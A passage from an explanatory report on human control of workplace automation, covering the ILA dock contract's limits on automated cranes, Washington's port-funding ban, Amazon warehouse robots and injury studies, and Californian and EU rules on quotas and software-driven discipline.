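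Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and checking the robot's behaviour against the approved exit. Random timing can reveal problems at moments the engineers didn't think of, but it takes many trials. If the robot behaves badly during 2 per cent of its cycle, 50 random withdrawals have about a 64 per cent chance of finding the problem, and it takes about 150 to reach 95 per cent. Engineers should therefore also test the moments they already suspect, such as when the gripper opens or the robot shifts its weight.

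He also wants companies to record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. During a two-second delay, a robot moving at one metre a second travels two metres. The approver's name matters if someone gets hurt during the exit, when the person who withdrew permission may have believed the robot had already stopped.

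## Dock contracts and laws that require human operators

On the docks of the eastern United States, a union contract covers whether an employer may introduce a machine at all and how many people will work it. These decisions come earlier than interlocks and stop buttons, which protect people from a robot that a company has already bought. European policy papers would call this kind of control being "in command".

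The contract followed a three-day strike in October 2024 by the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. The strike ended with a 62 per cent pay rise over six years but no agreement on automation. The union was ready to strike again in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025), but the two sides reached a deal six days before the deadline. Its terms are in Article XI of the *Master Contract* between the union and the United States Maritime Alliance, which bargains for shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

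### What the contract bans

While the contract is in force, employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment. The ban is narrow because the contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction" and sets no minimum amount of interaction. A crane that works alone all night, except when a person frees one stuck container, is arguably not fully automated. The ban on whole terminals may have even less effect. HANSA's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found in 2021 that no fully automated container terminal existed anywhere.

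A separate clause bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. Like California's tractor rule, the clause specifies where the operator must be. It doesn't protect human control of the machine, since a remote operator can control every movement of the crane. The contract gives no reason for the ban, but one possible reason is that a person in the cab may still see in fog or rain that obscures a camera's view.

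The contract is more permissive about yard cranes, which straddle the container stacks on rails or rubber tyres. Rail-mounted cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. An employer may run new yard cranes remotely, but the operator must have control of the container's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane is serving ships or trucks. The terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it is working ships and trucks at the same time. If it is working only ships, the local parties negotiate the number, and the union and the alliance must both approve it. The contract sets no minimum number of operators for times when a crane serves only trucks or rearranges the stack.

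### How a crane and its operator share a lift

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, calls port equipment semi-automated if a person guides the container through the "final inches", either on board or remotely. Its report *Port Infrastructure* (2024) defines fully automated equipment as needing no human intervention.

Suppose a truck arrives to collect a container. Software sends the crane to the right stack, lowers the frame that grips the container, lifts it and carries it to the truck lane. The crane then waits for an operator at a desk, who uses its cameras to line the container up with the truck and lowers it into place. This division of work makes sense because the stack is a regular grid with nobody in it, while trucks never park in exactly the same spot and a driver may be standing beside one.

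The contract could require more of the operator than this, because "control" of the container's movement might mean making the movement or only being able to take over from the software. An appendix argues that people can also do the work in the stack, even with gaps of two inches between containers, if they have cameras, position sensors and controls that stop the load swinging. It describes their precision as comparable to that of automation but cites no measurements.

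The staffing rule affects jobs more than the division of the lift does. Suppose each lift takes three minutes and needs the operator for 30 seconds (these numbers are invented). Twenty cranes would create enough work for three and a third operators. Trucks arrive in bunches, so a terminal might need six or seven operators to avoid long waits, but the contract requires twenty when the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. The extra operators add some safety, because an operator with one crane never has to rush a landing to get to the next. But if safety were the only aim, a limit on each operator's workload would be enough.

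### Up to seven months of notice and negotiation

Before buying any new technology, employers must write to the union's local branches and to the two heads of a joint committee, which has three members from each side. The sample letter includes a statement that the employer has not yet bought anything. The letter must explain how the technology would affect safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, and describe the proposed staffing, any new work for each craft, and the training.

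The employer and the local branches then have 120 days to agree, and can try out the equipment for up to 30 of them. If they don't agree, the joint committee has 30 days to resolve the remaining issues. Anything still unresolved goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The process can therefore take up to 210 days plus the hearing, unless both sides agree to extend it, and the result is binding.

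This procedure gives the union much more than the right to be heard that European consultation law provides, but it does not give the union a veto over semi-automated cranes. An arbitrator can impose staffing terms that the union opposes. It is unclear whether an arbitrator could refuse a crane altogether, although the contract seems to assume that the crane will go into service once the procedure is complete.

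Employers must describe the effects on safety, but approval depends on staffing and protections for the workforce. The contract sets no injury rate that a new crane must beat, and a crane that would clearly prevent deaths has to go through the same steps as one that only saves money. A faster route for "minor technology" is open only to changes that do not affect staffing, job functions or working hours. A new collision sensor would probably qualify. Both heads of the committee must agree to use this route, and they have 15 days to reply.

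The union can later request an independent audit of whether the technology performs as the employer said it would. If the audit finds that a terminal broke the technology article, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the local workforce. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. If employers put injury figures in their letters, these audits could produce the before-and-after comparisons that research on ports lacks, but the contract doesn't require anyone to publish them.

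### One crane under two definitions

Washington State uses a very different definition of full automation. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5995* (2026) bars public port authorities from spending their money on "fully automated marine container cargo handling equipment", a term that covers any such machine that someone operates or monitors from a distance, "with or without the exercise of human intervention or control". The ban dates from 2021, and the 2026 law removed its expiry date of 31 December 2031, though Chirls presents the ban as new in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation*.

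Software might control an electric yard crane for the whole lift, including the last few inches, while a supervisor at a desk watches six such cranes and takes over when one has trouble. Under the dock contract, the crane isn't fully automated because a person interacts with it, but having one person for six cranes violates the staffing minimum when ships and trucks are both being served. The employer could comply by hiring five more people. Under Washington law, the crane is fully automated even if a person steers it by joystick for the entire lift.

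Congress used a third test for a grant programme for zero-emission port equipment. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the grants can pay only for equipment that is "human-operated or human-maintained". People maintain almost every machine, so the test excludes very little equipment.

| Electric yard crane | Dock contract | Washington port money | Federal grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the cab | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
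| One remote operator per crane | Allowed after the procedure | Barred | Allowed |
| One remote supervisor for six cranes | Not "fully automated", but breaks the staffing minimum at busy times | Barred | Allowed if people maintain it |
| Nobody operating or watching it | Banned | Outside the literal definition | Allowed if people maintain it |

The last row shows a flaw in Washington's wording. A crane that nobody operates or monitors remotely is not "fully automated" under the statute, even though it is the most automated kind. A crane with a driver on board might count if it sends engine data to a workshop, because it is then "remotely monitored". A court would probably avoid both results by considering the law's purpose, but legislators could have avoided them by defining automation by what the machine does.

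The two definitions conflict, but no crane has to satisfy both, because the ILA's contract does not cover Washington's dockworkers, who belong to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). The contract limits the equipment that employers may use, while the statute limits only the spending of public money. A private company that rents a terminal in Seattle can apparently still buy a remote crane with its own funds.

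Washington's law was mainly meant to protect jobs. The summary of testimony in Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5995* (2026) mentions safe operation once and otherwise concerns employment, communities and the use of taxes. MM&P's *Celebrating a 1st of its kind in the nation!*, from a union of ships' officers that lobbied for the bill, also describes it as a way to stop public money from automating port jobs. Voters can reasonably decline to pay for replacing their neighbours. But protecting jobs doesn't require the definition to deny public money to a crane that keeps one operator in work and makes that person safer by moving them from the yard to an office.

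### The cranes at Norfolk

In April 2025, a month after the ILA contract was signed, union members found new semi-automated yard cranes going up at Norfolk International Terminals in Virginia. The union says nobody had notified it. That summer, it sued the Virginia Port Authority and its chief executive, Stephen Edwards (Virginia Mercury, *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations*, 2025).

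The central question in the case was who has to follow the contract. Virginia law prevents state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the port authority had created a separate body, Virginia International Terminals, to run the docks and deal with the ILA. The operator is bound by the contract, but the port authority buys the cranes. When the union filed grievances, the operator replied that it couldn't comply because it didn't buy or install the equipment. The port authority said it had no duty to recognise the contract because it wasn't the employer. The union accused the authority of interfering with the contract and asked the court to forbid it from doing so again.

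Federal judge Jamar Walker dismissed the suit in February 2026. Chirls, in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the union can file again. There has been no report that it has. Chirls also writes that the judge acknowledged that the operator had violated the contract by installing the cranes without consulting the union. Judges normally assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so this acknowledgment was probably not a finding of fact.

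The contract requires employers to complete the procedure before they purchase equipment, and an operator that purchased nothing can say it complied. That defence is weaker against another clause, which bars anyone from implementing new technology, whoever bought it, until the parties agree on staffing or complete the procedure. The union could pursue a claim under that clause through the contract's grievance process, without suing the port authority. At $10,000 a day, a violation lasting a year would cost the operator $3.65 million.

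According to S&P Global, the port credits the semi-automated cranes at Norfolk with helping it handle surges of imports. The cranes also keep a physical barrier between the stacks and the trucks, so heavy equipment is less likely to hit a driver or a dockworker. The lawsuit, as reported, did not dispute these benefits. The union complained that it had a right to negotiate first.

### Driverless trucks in Australia

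The Maritime Union of Australia has no comparable procedure to enforce against DP World, a Dubai-based company that plans to introduce driverless trucks at its four Australian container terminals. *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes an advertising campaign that the union began in July 2026. The union objects that the company is acting without public consent, proper rules or government oversight, and estimates that up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 per cent of the workforce, are at risk. It cannot legally strike until its current agreement expires in 2028, so it wants Parliament to give workers more power to bargain over new technology.

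The union is also demanding a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs automation puts at risk. The AZB's *Australian dock workers demand 28-hour work week as AI expands at ports* (2026) puts their current week at about 32 to 35 hours. The shorter week would save relatively few jobs. If 1,000 jobs are 60 per cent of the total, about 670 would remain. Dividing the same hours into 28-hour weeks would raise that to about 760 to 840. Most of the threatened jobs would still disappear, and the remaining workers would earn 14 to 25 per cent more per hour. The demand is therefore better understood as a claim to a share of the gains from automation, which the union calls a "social dividend".

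The union's economic evidence comes from a report it commissioned from the Centre for International Corporate Tax Accountability and Research. The centre found that dockworkers' wages had fallen from about half of DP World's Australian revenue to about a third since 2019, while revenue grew. That supports the union's argument that workers don't automatically benefit when the company does well, but it doesn't show that wages themselves fell. If revenue rises by half and the wage bill stays the same, the wage share falls from a half to a third. The driverless trucks can't explain the change, since they have not yet arrived.

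DP World has publicly offered less support for its case. Fakti.bg's *Dockers demand 28-hour workweek due to AI* reports that in 2025 its Asia Pacific chief executive, Glenn Hilton, called AI a necessity and no longer a choice. The company may mean that rival ports will take its business if it doesn't automate, but figures would make that claim more convincing. Musa (2026) reports in *DP World to trial autonomous logistics at Dubai’s Jebel Ali Port* that the company will begin using self-driving technology at Jebel Ali, where it runs more than 900 vehicles, and could extend it to some 60 ports and terminals.

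Injuries are a small part of the reported campaign, though dockworkers have an obvious interest in how driverless trucks behave around people on foot. The union is also objecting to shift-scheduling software that DP World is testing, and requiring a driver in every truck would not prevent its use.

### Whether automated terminals injure fewer people

The ports and companies that GAO interviewed generally agreed that automation can improve safety by keeping people away from heavy machines. Of the 34 organisations GAO spoke to, 25 were ports or terminal operators and two were unions. GAO found no available data on the effects of automation, so its report reflects opinion in the industry rather than injury rates.

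One terminal operator reported two or three injuries a month before it installed automated yard cranes, and none in the months since. This is unlikely to be luck, because if injuries had continued at two a month, three months without one would occur only about once in 400 times. But GAO doesn't give the number of months or the hours people worked, and traffic may have been lighter while workers got used to the new cranes. Even if safety did improve, the figures don't show whether the cause was the software or the removal of people from the container stacks.

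If the safety benefit comes from separating people and machines, a crane that a person controls from an office also provides it. The ILA contract allows this in the yard, so employers can have much of the benefit and still employ one operator per crane. That benefit is lost at the ship's side, where the contract requires operators to stay in the crane. Another terminal told GAO that its gate clerks once worked among nearly 5,000 trucks a day and now check the same information from a distance, so they kept their jobs while moving out of the traffic.

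A 2021 International Transport Forum study found no compelling case for automation on safety, productivity or handling costs, according to WorldCargo News' *Port automation ‘not entirely convincing’, says report*. This is compatible with GAO's interviews, because a benefit can be real and still lack good evidence. But employers shouldn't present safer terminals as a proven result, and unions can't cite the study as proof that operators on board prevent injuries.

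### Whether they move more containers

Port industry leaders and dockworkers' unions have opposite interests in automation, but both have reported that it often fails to raise productivity. In a 2017 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, industry leaders thought that automated ports were safer and more predictable than conventional ones but generally less productive. Some automated ports earned returns on investment up to a percentage point below the industry's usual 8 per cent. PortNews' *Automation?* reports that a study dockworkers' federations commissioned from a transport research centre also found that full automation didn't raise productivity.

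The survey is old, and equipment has improved since. But two operators told GAO for its 2024 report that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Andrew Von Ah, who led GAO's work, told SupplyChainBrain that automation "doesn't always work as intended". PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation* describes a survey by port economists, which found that the benefits often fell short of expectations but sometimes exceeded them.

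Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, which lets a terminal store more on the same land even if each crane moves fewer containers an hour. A port with no room to expand might sensibly accept slower cranes. Terminals can also run automated equipment around the clock, but some of GAO's interviewees saw little point in this when warehouses are closed and trucks don't come at night. Bad weather and unexpected problems also delay work at automated terminals.

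Comparisons between countries don't settle whether automation makes ports more productive. East Asian ports do well in the World Bank's performance index and American ones do badly, and many of the foreign ports are more automated. But the foreign ports also tend to be larger, and more of their containers go straight from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks. According to Freight News, the International Transport Forum found that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size matter more for productivity than its level of automation.

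The small size of Washington's terminals may also limit the effect of the state's law. One of GAO's interviewees estimated that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard twenty-foot containers a year before automated equipment pays off. Seattle and Tacoma together handle about 3.3 million, spread over at least four terminals. If the estimate is right, few terminals there would have wanted to make the purchases the law forbids.

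### Who gains and who loses work

According to The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity*, a manual terminal and a fully automated one cost about the same to build and run over 30 years. The automated one costs more to build and less to run. Union representatives told GAO that automation moves money from wages to equipment and is meant to raise operators' profits. They could add that, on these figures, society saves little in exchange for the lost jobs. Employers can reply that a rule requiring one operator per crane makes them pay for both the expensive equipment and the wages. Such a rule could discourage automation even where the contract permits it.

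On the West Coast, the union and employers cite job figures that seem to conflict. The Economic Roundtable, a research group working for the ILWU, concluded in 2022 that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of roughly 13,000 jobs, or about 650, according to SupplyChainBrain. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers, says in its *2025 PMA Annual Report* that the ILWU workforce has grown by 50 per cent since labour agreements began allowing advanced technology in 2002.

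Both figures could be correct, because trade grew and employers along the coast could hire more people overall while two terminals needed fewer. The association says productivity gains supported the higher volumes, but most of the coast's terminals had little automated equipment, so rising imports are at least as likely an explanation. To know how many jobs automation eliminated or created, someone would have to estimate employment at the same volume of trade without it.

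The international dockworkers' federations oppose terminal automation, but not technology itself. In a joint statement, the International Transport Workers' Federation and its partner say they will not accept changes that lead to compulsory job losses or worse conditions. Employers could meet that condition and still shrink the workforce by not replacing people who retire. The ILA contract commits both sides to developing a reliable way to audit the jobs that technology creates, but not to counting the jobs it eliminates.

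## Warehouses where software sets the pace

Driverless trucks and remote cranes take people out of the machine, while warehouse robots mostly take over the walking and heavy lifting and leave a person to pick goods off a shelf. That person has to work faster than before and is timed by software.

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles to collect the items for each order, while in a robotic one the picker stands at a station on the edge of a fenced floor. A low, wheeled robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to the station. A screen shows the picker which item to take. The picker finds it, scans it and puts it in a container, and the next robot moves up with another set of shelves. Each scan has a timestamp, so software can calculate how many items the picker handles in an hour.

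Most of the evidence comes from Amazon. According to Fortune (2019), the company had more than 200,000 of these robots in its American warehouses in 2019, twice as many as a year earlier.

### Who controls what at a picking station

| Decision | Who or what usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Which shelves come next | Routing software |
| Which item to take | Order software, through the screen |
| How to reach for the item | The picker, within the layout of the station |
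| How many items an hour are enough | Managers, or software that ranks pickers against each other |
| Whether the picker kept up | Tracking software |
| Whether to warn or dismiss the picker | A manager, often using the software's figures |

Most of these rows describe algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, explains that employers judge warehouse performance mainly by preset productivity metrics and check it against data from workers' handheld devices. Pickers have little job control because they decide only how to move their own arms and back.

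Amazon has given some workers the authority to stop its robots. Fortune describes an employee who goes onto the fenced floor to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She wears a belt that makes the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change route. The fence and the belt are sensible protection against collisions, but they don't help the picker at the station, who is unlikely to be hit by a robot but may repeat the same movement thousands of times in a shift.

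The newsroom Reveal found that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, and workers in robotic ones as many as 400, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2020). That is one item every 36 seconds compared with one every nine. Robots spare pickers the walk between shelves, so the faster pace doesn't make the work four times as hard. But pickers also lose the chance to rest their arms and straighten their backs as they walk.

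In 2015 federal OSHA sent Amazon a hazard alert letter about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. Kathleen Fagan, an OSHA medical officer, told Reveal that injuries will increase if robots move products faster and workers have to keep up.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

The best study of the question is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025). It compares yearly injury records for 2016 to 2020 from 141 Amazon warehouses, some robotic and some traditional.

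They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work, and as non-severe otherwise. Robotic warehouses had a 40 per cent lower rate of severe injuries and a 77 per cent higher rate of non-severe ones. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries that often put people on light duty, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account of the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason.

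Whether robots increase the total number of injuries depends on what share of injuries are severe to begin with. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, half of them severe. With robots, the 50 severe injuries would fall to 30 and the other 50 would rise to about 89, for a total of 119. At these rates, the total falls only if more than about 66 per cent of injuries are severe before robots are introduced. A total also counts a broken hip and a sore wrist equally, which few people would accept, though a sore wrist can become permanent.

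Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses to automate, which weakens comparisons between robotic and traditional ones. Robotic warehouses might be newer, handle different goods or report injuries more diligently. Burtch and colleagues therefore also compared busy periods, such as Prime Day and Black Friday, with the rest of the year. During busy periods, strains and sprains rose in robotic warehouses relative to traditional ones, and relative to cuts, fractures and bruises. More diligent reporting would presumably raise all kinds of injury all year round, so a faster pace explains the pattern much better. However, new seasonal workers may also strain themselves more easily at a station where they never have to walk.

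How companies classify injuries could explain part of the result. If a robotic warehouse has more light jobs available, an injured picker can move to one and stay at work, and the company then records the injury as non-severe instead of severe. But reclassifying injuries doesn't add any, so it could explain the whole rise in non-severe injuries only if severe ones had made up about two-thirds of the total.

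The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than the older kind. They also described targets that were in some cases two to three times as high, and repetition that burned some workers out and led others to "zone out". Workers can reasonably prefer the robotic job even if they get hurt more often in it.

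Reveal's earlier analysis of internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses found injury rates 50 per cent higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon disputed Reveal's label "serious injury" and said that the time it gives people to recuperate inflated the numbers. Reveal's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 40 per cent fall, because a count that covers workers on light duty includes many of the injuries that increased.

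### What Amazon's own studies found

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*. The 18-month investigation had access to some of Amazon's internal documents, which are more interesting than the report's injury statistics.

ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* describes Project Soteria, a study that Amazon began in 2020 to find out what put its workers at risk of injury. During the pandemic, the company had temporarily given workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. The Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. According to the article, Amazon's leaders refused because this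 might "negatively impact" productivity, and told the team to look for ways to improve productivity instead.

Project Soteria tested almost exactly the change at issue, because the penalty for slowness went away while the robots stayed the same. Its evidence is weaker than an experiment's, since the pandemic also changed staffing, spacing and the number of orders. But Amazon had the data to separate these effects and good reason to do so.

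A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before their risk of lower-back injury increased. Silicon UK reports that Amazon did not adopt a rule to keep workers below that number, again because of concern about productivity. If each item took one such movement, a picker handling 400 items an hour would reach the limit in just under five hours, and a picker handling 100 would not reach it during the shift. This comparison is rough because an item may take more or less than one of the movements Amazon counted.

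The injury statistics need more care because sources differ on the gap between Amazon and other warehouses. Senate investigators found that Amazon recorded 30 per cent more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023 (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds*, 2024). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reports a much larger gap in serious injuries, with 6.1 per 100 workers at Amazon compared with 3.0 at other warehouses (*Same Day Injury*, 2024).

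Part of the difference may come from the comparison group. Amazon employed 35 per cent of American warehouse workers that year, so its injury rate raises any industry average that includes it. If the 30 per cent figure uses such an average, Amazon's rate was about 55 per cent above the rate at other companies' warehouses. The rest of the difference probably comes from the definition of "serious". The Senate HELP Committee's documents use the word for injuries that made people miss work or switch to modified duty, including many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

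None of these company-wide rates isolates the effect of robots, because Amazon differs from other warehouse firms in many ways. Data from peak periods are more informative. The Senate HELP Committee's interim report, *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024), used Amazon's own data to show a rate of more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day in 2019. The union coalition found that injuries rose by as much as 59 per cent around busy periods in 2023. Amazon also needs more labour then, so part of that rise would occur even if the risk per hour stayed the same.

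Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. In a survey for *Pain Points* (2023), a report from the University of Illinois Chicago's Center for Urban Economic Development, 41 per cent of Amazon workers said they felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time. Of those workers, 53 per cent reported an injury. People who have been hurt may remember the pressure more clearly, so the survey can't show which came first.

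Amazon called the main premise of the Senate report "fundamentally flawed" and accused the investigators of twisting information to support a false narrative. It said it was proud of its progress on safety. The report deserves some suspicion, because one party's staff wrote it and selected documents can mislead. Amazon could answer much of the report by publishing the Soteria and Elderwand analyses in full.

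### Does the machine determine the work rate?

Section 1.1.6 of the EU's Machinery Regulation seems to address this problem directly, since it includes the principle of avoiding a work rate determined by the machine. The section protects operators, and a picker who uses the station's screen and scanner probably counts as one.

In Supply Chain Dive, Leif Jentoft of RightHand Robotics, which makes picking arms, rejected the comparison of workers who don't keep up to *I Love Lucy*. He attributed the pressure to customers who want fast delivery. A manufacturer would also reply that if a picker slows down, the robots can hold the next set of shelves still until the picker is ready, and nothing falls on the floor. On this view, the employer's target determines the rate.

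This describes a station with a queue and no timer well. It is less convincing if the software releases shelves at a fixed interval or the screen counts down the seconds for each item, because the machine then determines the rate in the ordinary meaning of the words. A designer who wanted to comply could let the picker call the next shelves with a button, leave out the countdown, and allow short pauses that the system doesn't report as idle time.

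The rule covers less when the software comes from a different supplier. The regulation applies to software that forms part of a machine, but to software sold separately only if it performs a safety function. A program that counts scans and ranks pickers performs no safety function, so a warehouse can buy it from another company and install it beside a compliant station. The same countdown would fall under section 1.1.6 if the robot manufacturer built it into the station, but probably not if the employer added it later.

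A warehouse company that builds robots for its own use would find this argument harder to make, because the regulation treats it as a manufacturer. It would have to claim that the tracking program is a separate product and not part of the station it designed. Even if that claim failed, section 1.1.6 wouldn't set a maximum number of items. An employer can leave the machine unchanged and raise the target from 250 items an hour to 350, and workplace law, not machinery law, governs that decision.

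### Quota laws in American states

California regulates warehouse quotas directly through Assembly Bill 701, which took effect in 2022. Large warehouse employers must give workers a written description of each quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty for falling short. The California Senate Labor Committee (2026) summarised these disclosure duties when it considered a later bill on workplace software.

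An employer also may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet, or that conflicts with health and safety law. Workers who think a quota does this can request their own speed data for the previous 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Oregon and Washington have since passed similar laws.

These rights can help a worker dispute a warning, but the law sets no maximum pace. It allows a quota of 400 items an hour if the picker can still take every break and no safety rule forbids it. The picker is told the quota but has no say in setting it.

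Enforcement has also concentrated on disclosure. In June 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it compares workers with their colleagues instead of setting fixed quotas. Such a comparison may be harder on workers than a fixed quota, since each person who speeds up raises the standard for everyone else.

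The fine doesn't show that the law reduced injuries. To find out, researchers could compare strains per hour worked in Californian warehouses with those in states without a quota law, before and after 2022. Federal OSHA began releasing Amazon's case-by-case injury records in 2024, but they start with 2023, so they would help only with the later years.

Senator Edward Markey and others introduced a Warehouse Worker Protection Act in Congress in May 2024. It would have required employers to disclose speed quotas and prohibited dangerous ones (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2024). A prohibition would address the pace more directly than disclosure, but someone would have to decide which speeds are dangerous. Amazon's figure of 1,940 movements shows that a company can estimate this threshold, at least for one task and one part of the body.

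### California's law on dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 947, which its author calls the No Robo Bosses Act. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the country. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

The central rule in the text reproduced by GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) is that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the worker.

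Suppose software reports that a picker averaged 240 items an hour against a target of 300 and recommends a warning. The reviewer may corroborate this with outside information, such as a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses, but the statute also allows them to use data that the system itself collected or used. A reviewer could therefore confirm the average of 240 from the scan records and approve the warning, without being required to ask whether the target of 300 was reasonable.

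A conscientious reviewer could check whether the picker's station had waited for shelves for an hour that day. If it had, the average would be misleading and the employer couldn't use it. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to be trained, independent of the picker's manager, or free to spend more than a minute on the case.

The employer must give the employee a written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. On request, the employer must also provide a meaningful description of the employee's own data. The employee has no right of appeal. They can complain to the labour commissioner about a breach of the procedure, but not about the merits of the warning.

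The strongest clause shifts the burden of proof to the employer. In a legal case under these rules, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. This helps employees, who rarely know what role software played. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large company, although courts can award other remedies.

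The law may not cover every tracking program. An automated decision system must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion. A program that ranks pickers and flags the slowest seems to qualify, but a plain list of scans probably doesn't, because the statute excludes databases and other compilations of data. A manager who reads the list and dismisses whoever is at the bottom may therefore not need to involve a second person.

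A collective agreement can exempt its parties from the law if it explicitly waives the law, covers wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. This may suit a union that would rather negotiate a limit on pace than rely on a procedure for warnings.

Senate Bill 947 doesn't require a person to be involved in setting targets or assigning tasks. Its ban on using software to violate safety law could apply to an unsafe pace of work, but only where a safety rule already restricts that pace.

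### Platform workers in Europe

The EU has given stronger rights to people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

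The directive, whose rules the European Commission has urged governments to adopt, lets workers ask for a person to review important automated decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions, according to Mediafax's *Curierii și șoferii care lucrează prin aplicații, vizați de noi reglementări*. The platform has two weeks to reply. The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. That rule addresses the pace of work more directly than anything in California's dismissal law, though courts and inspectors will have to decide much of what counts as "undue".

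National laws still lag behind. Greece's labour ministry, for example, submitted a bill that would require human oversight of significant decisions, according to Dnews' *Greece Moves to Rein In AI-Driven Workplace Decisions, Strengthen Gig Worker Rights*.

A courier who works through an app can demand a human review of a blocked account, but a warehouse picker with an ordinary employment contract has to rely on more general law. The EU's data protection regulation gives people, in principle, a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer can often avoid that rule by having a manager make the final decision. The AI Act treats some employment software as high-risk, but a timer with a fixed target may not meet its definition of AI.

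### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission wants to extend protection to ordinary employees with a Quality Jobs Act. The first consultation ended in January 2026 and drew responses from 12 trade union bodies and 22 employers' organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026). The second ran until 28 September and covered transparency in automated decisions, limits on monitoring, stress at work, subcontracting and enforcement.

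The ETUC has demanded a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. In August, Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* reported that the Commission had not yet decided whether to propose even an explicit right to contest them. The European Parliament had asked for stronger guarantees in December 2025, but its resolution is not binding, as Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out.

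At the end of November 2026, executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu still hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. The Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so no warehouse has to comply with the act yet.

The Social Europe article argues that new law is needed because a system can follow every data protection rule and still impose an unreasonable target. This is a better argument than the usual one about privacy. The article calls for the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from others. Keeping employers responsible would close the gap that the Machinery Regulation leaves for separately supplied programs. The article also calls for unions to bargain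 over the introduction and design of such systems, because workers who hear about one shortly before installation can't influence it.

Employers, at least in Poland, are less hostile to the plan than the unions' campaign might suggest. Otto reports in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* that Robert Lisicki of the employers' confederation Lewiatan called the Commission's first description of AI and algorithmic management balanced and welcomed its support for innovation. The confederation worried more about possible limits on subcontracting. Existing laws mostly cover platforms, personal data or certain kinds of AI, so the view of the EESC's employers that these laws are enough is unconvincing for pickers.

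Employers would have a stronger objection to a right to contest every automated decision. If a picker handles 300 items an hour, software makes 3,000 small decisions about that worker in a ten-hour shift, and nobody can review them individually. A workable right would have to apply instead to the target, the method of measurement and any penalty.

### Whether a manager's approval gives workers control

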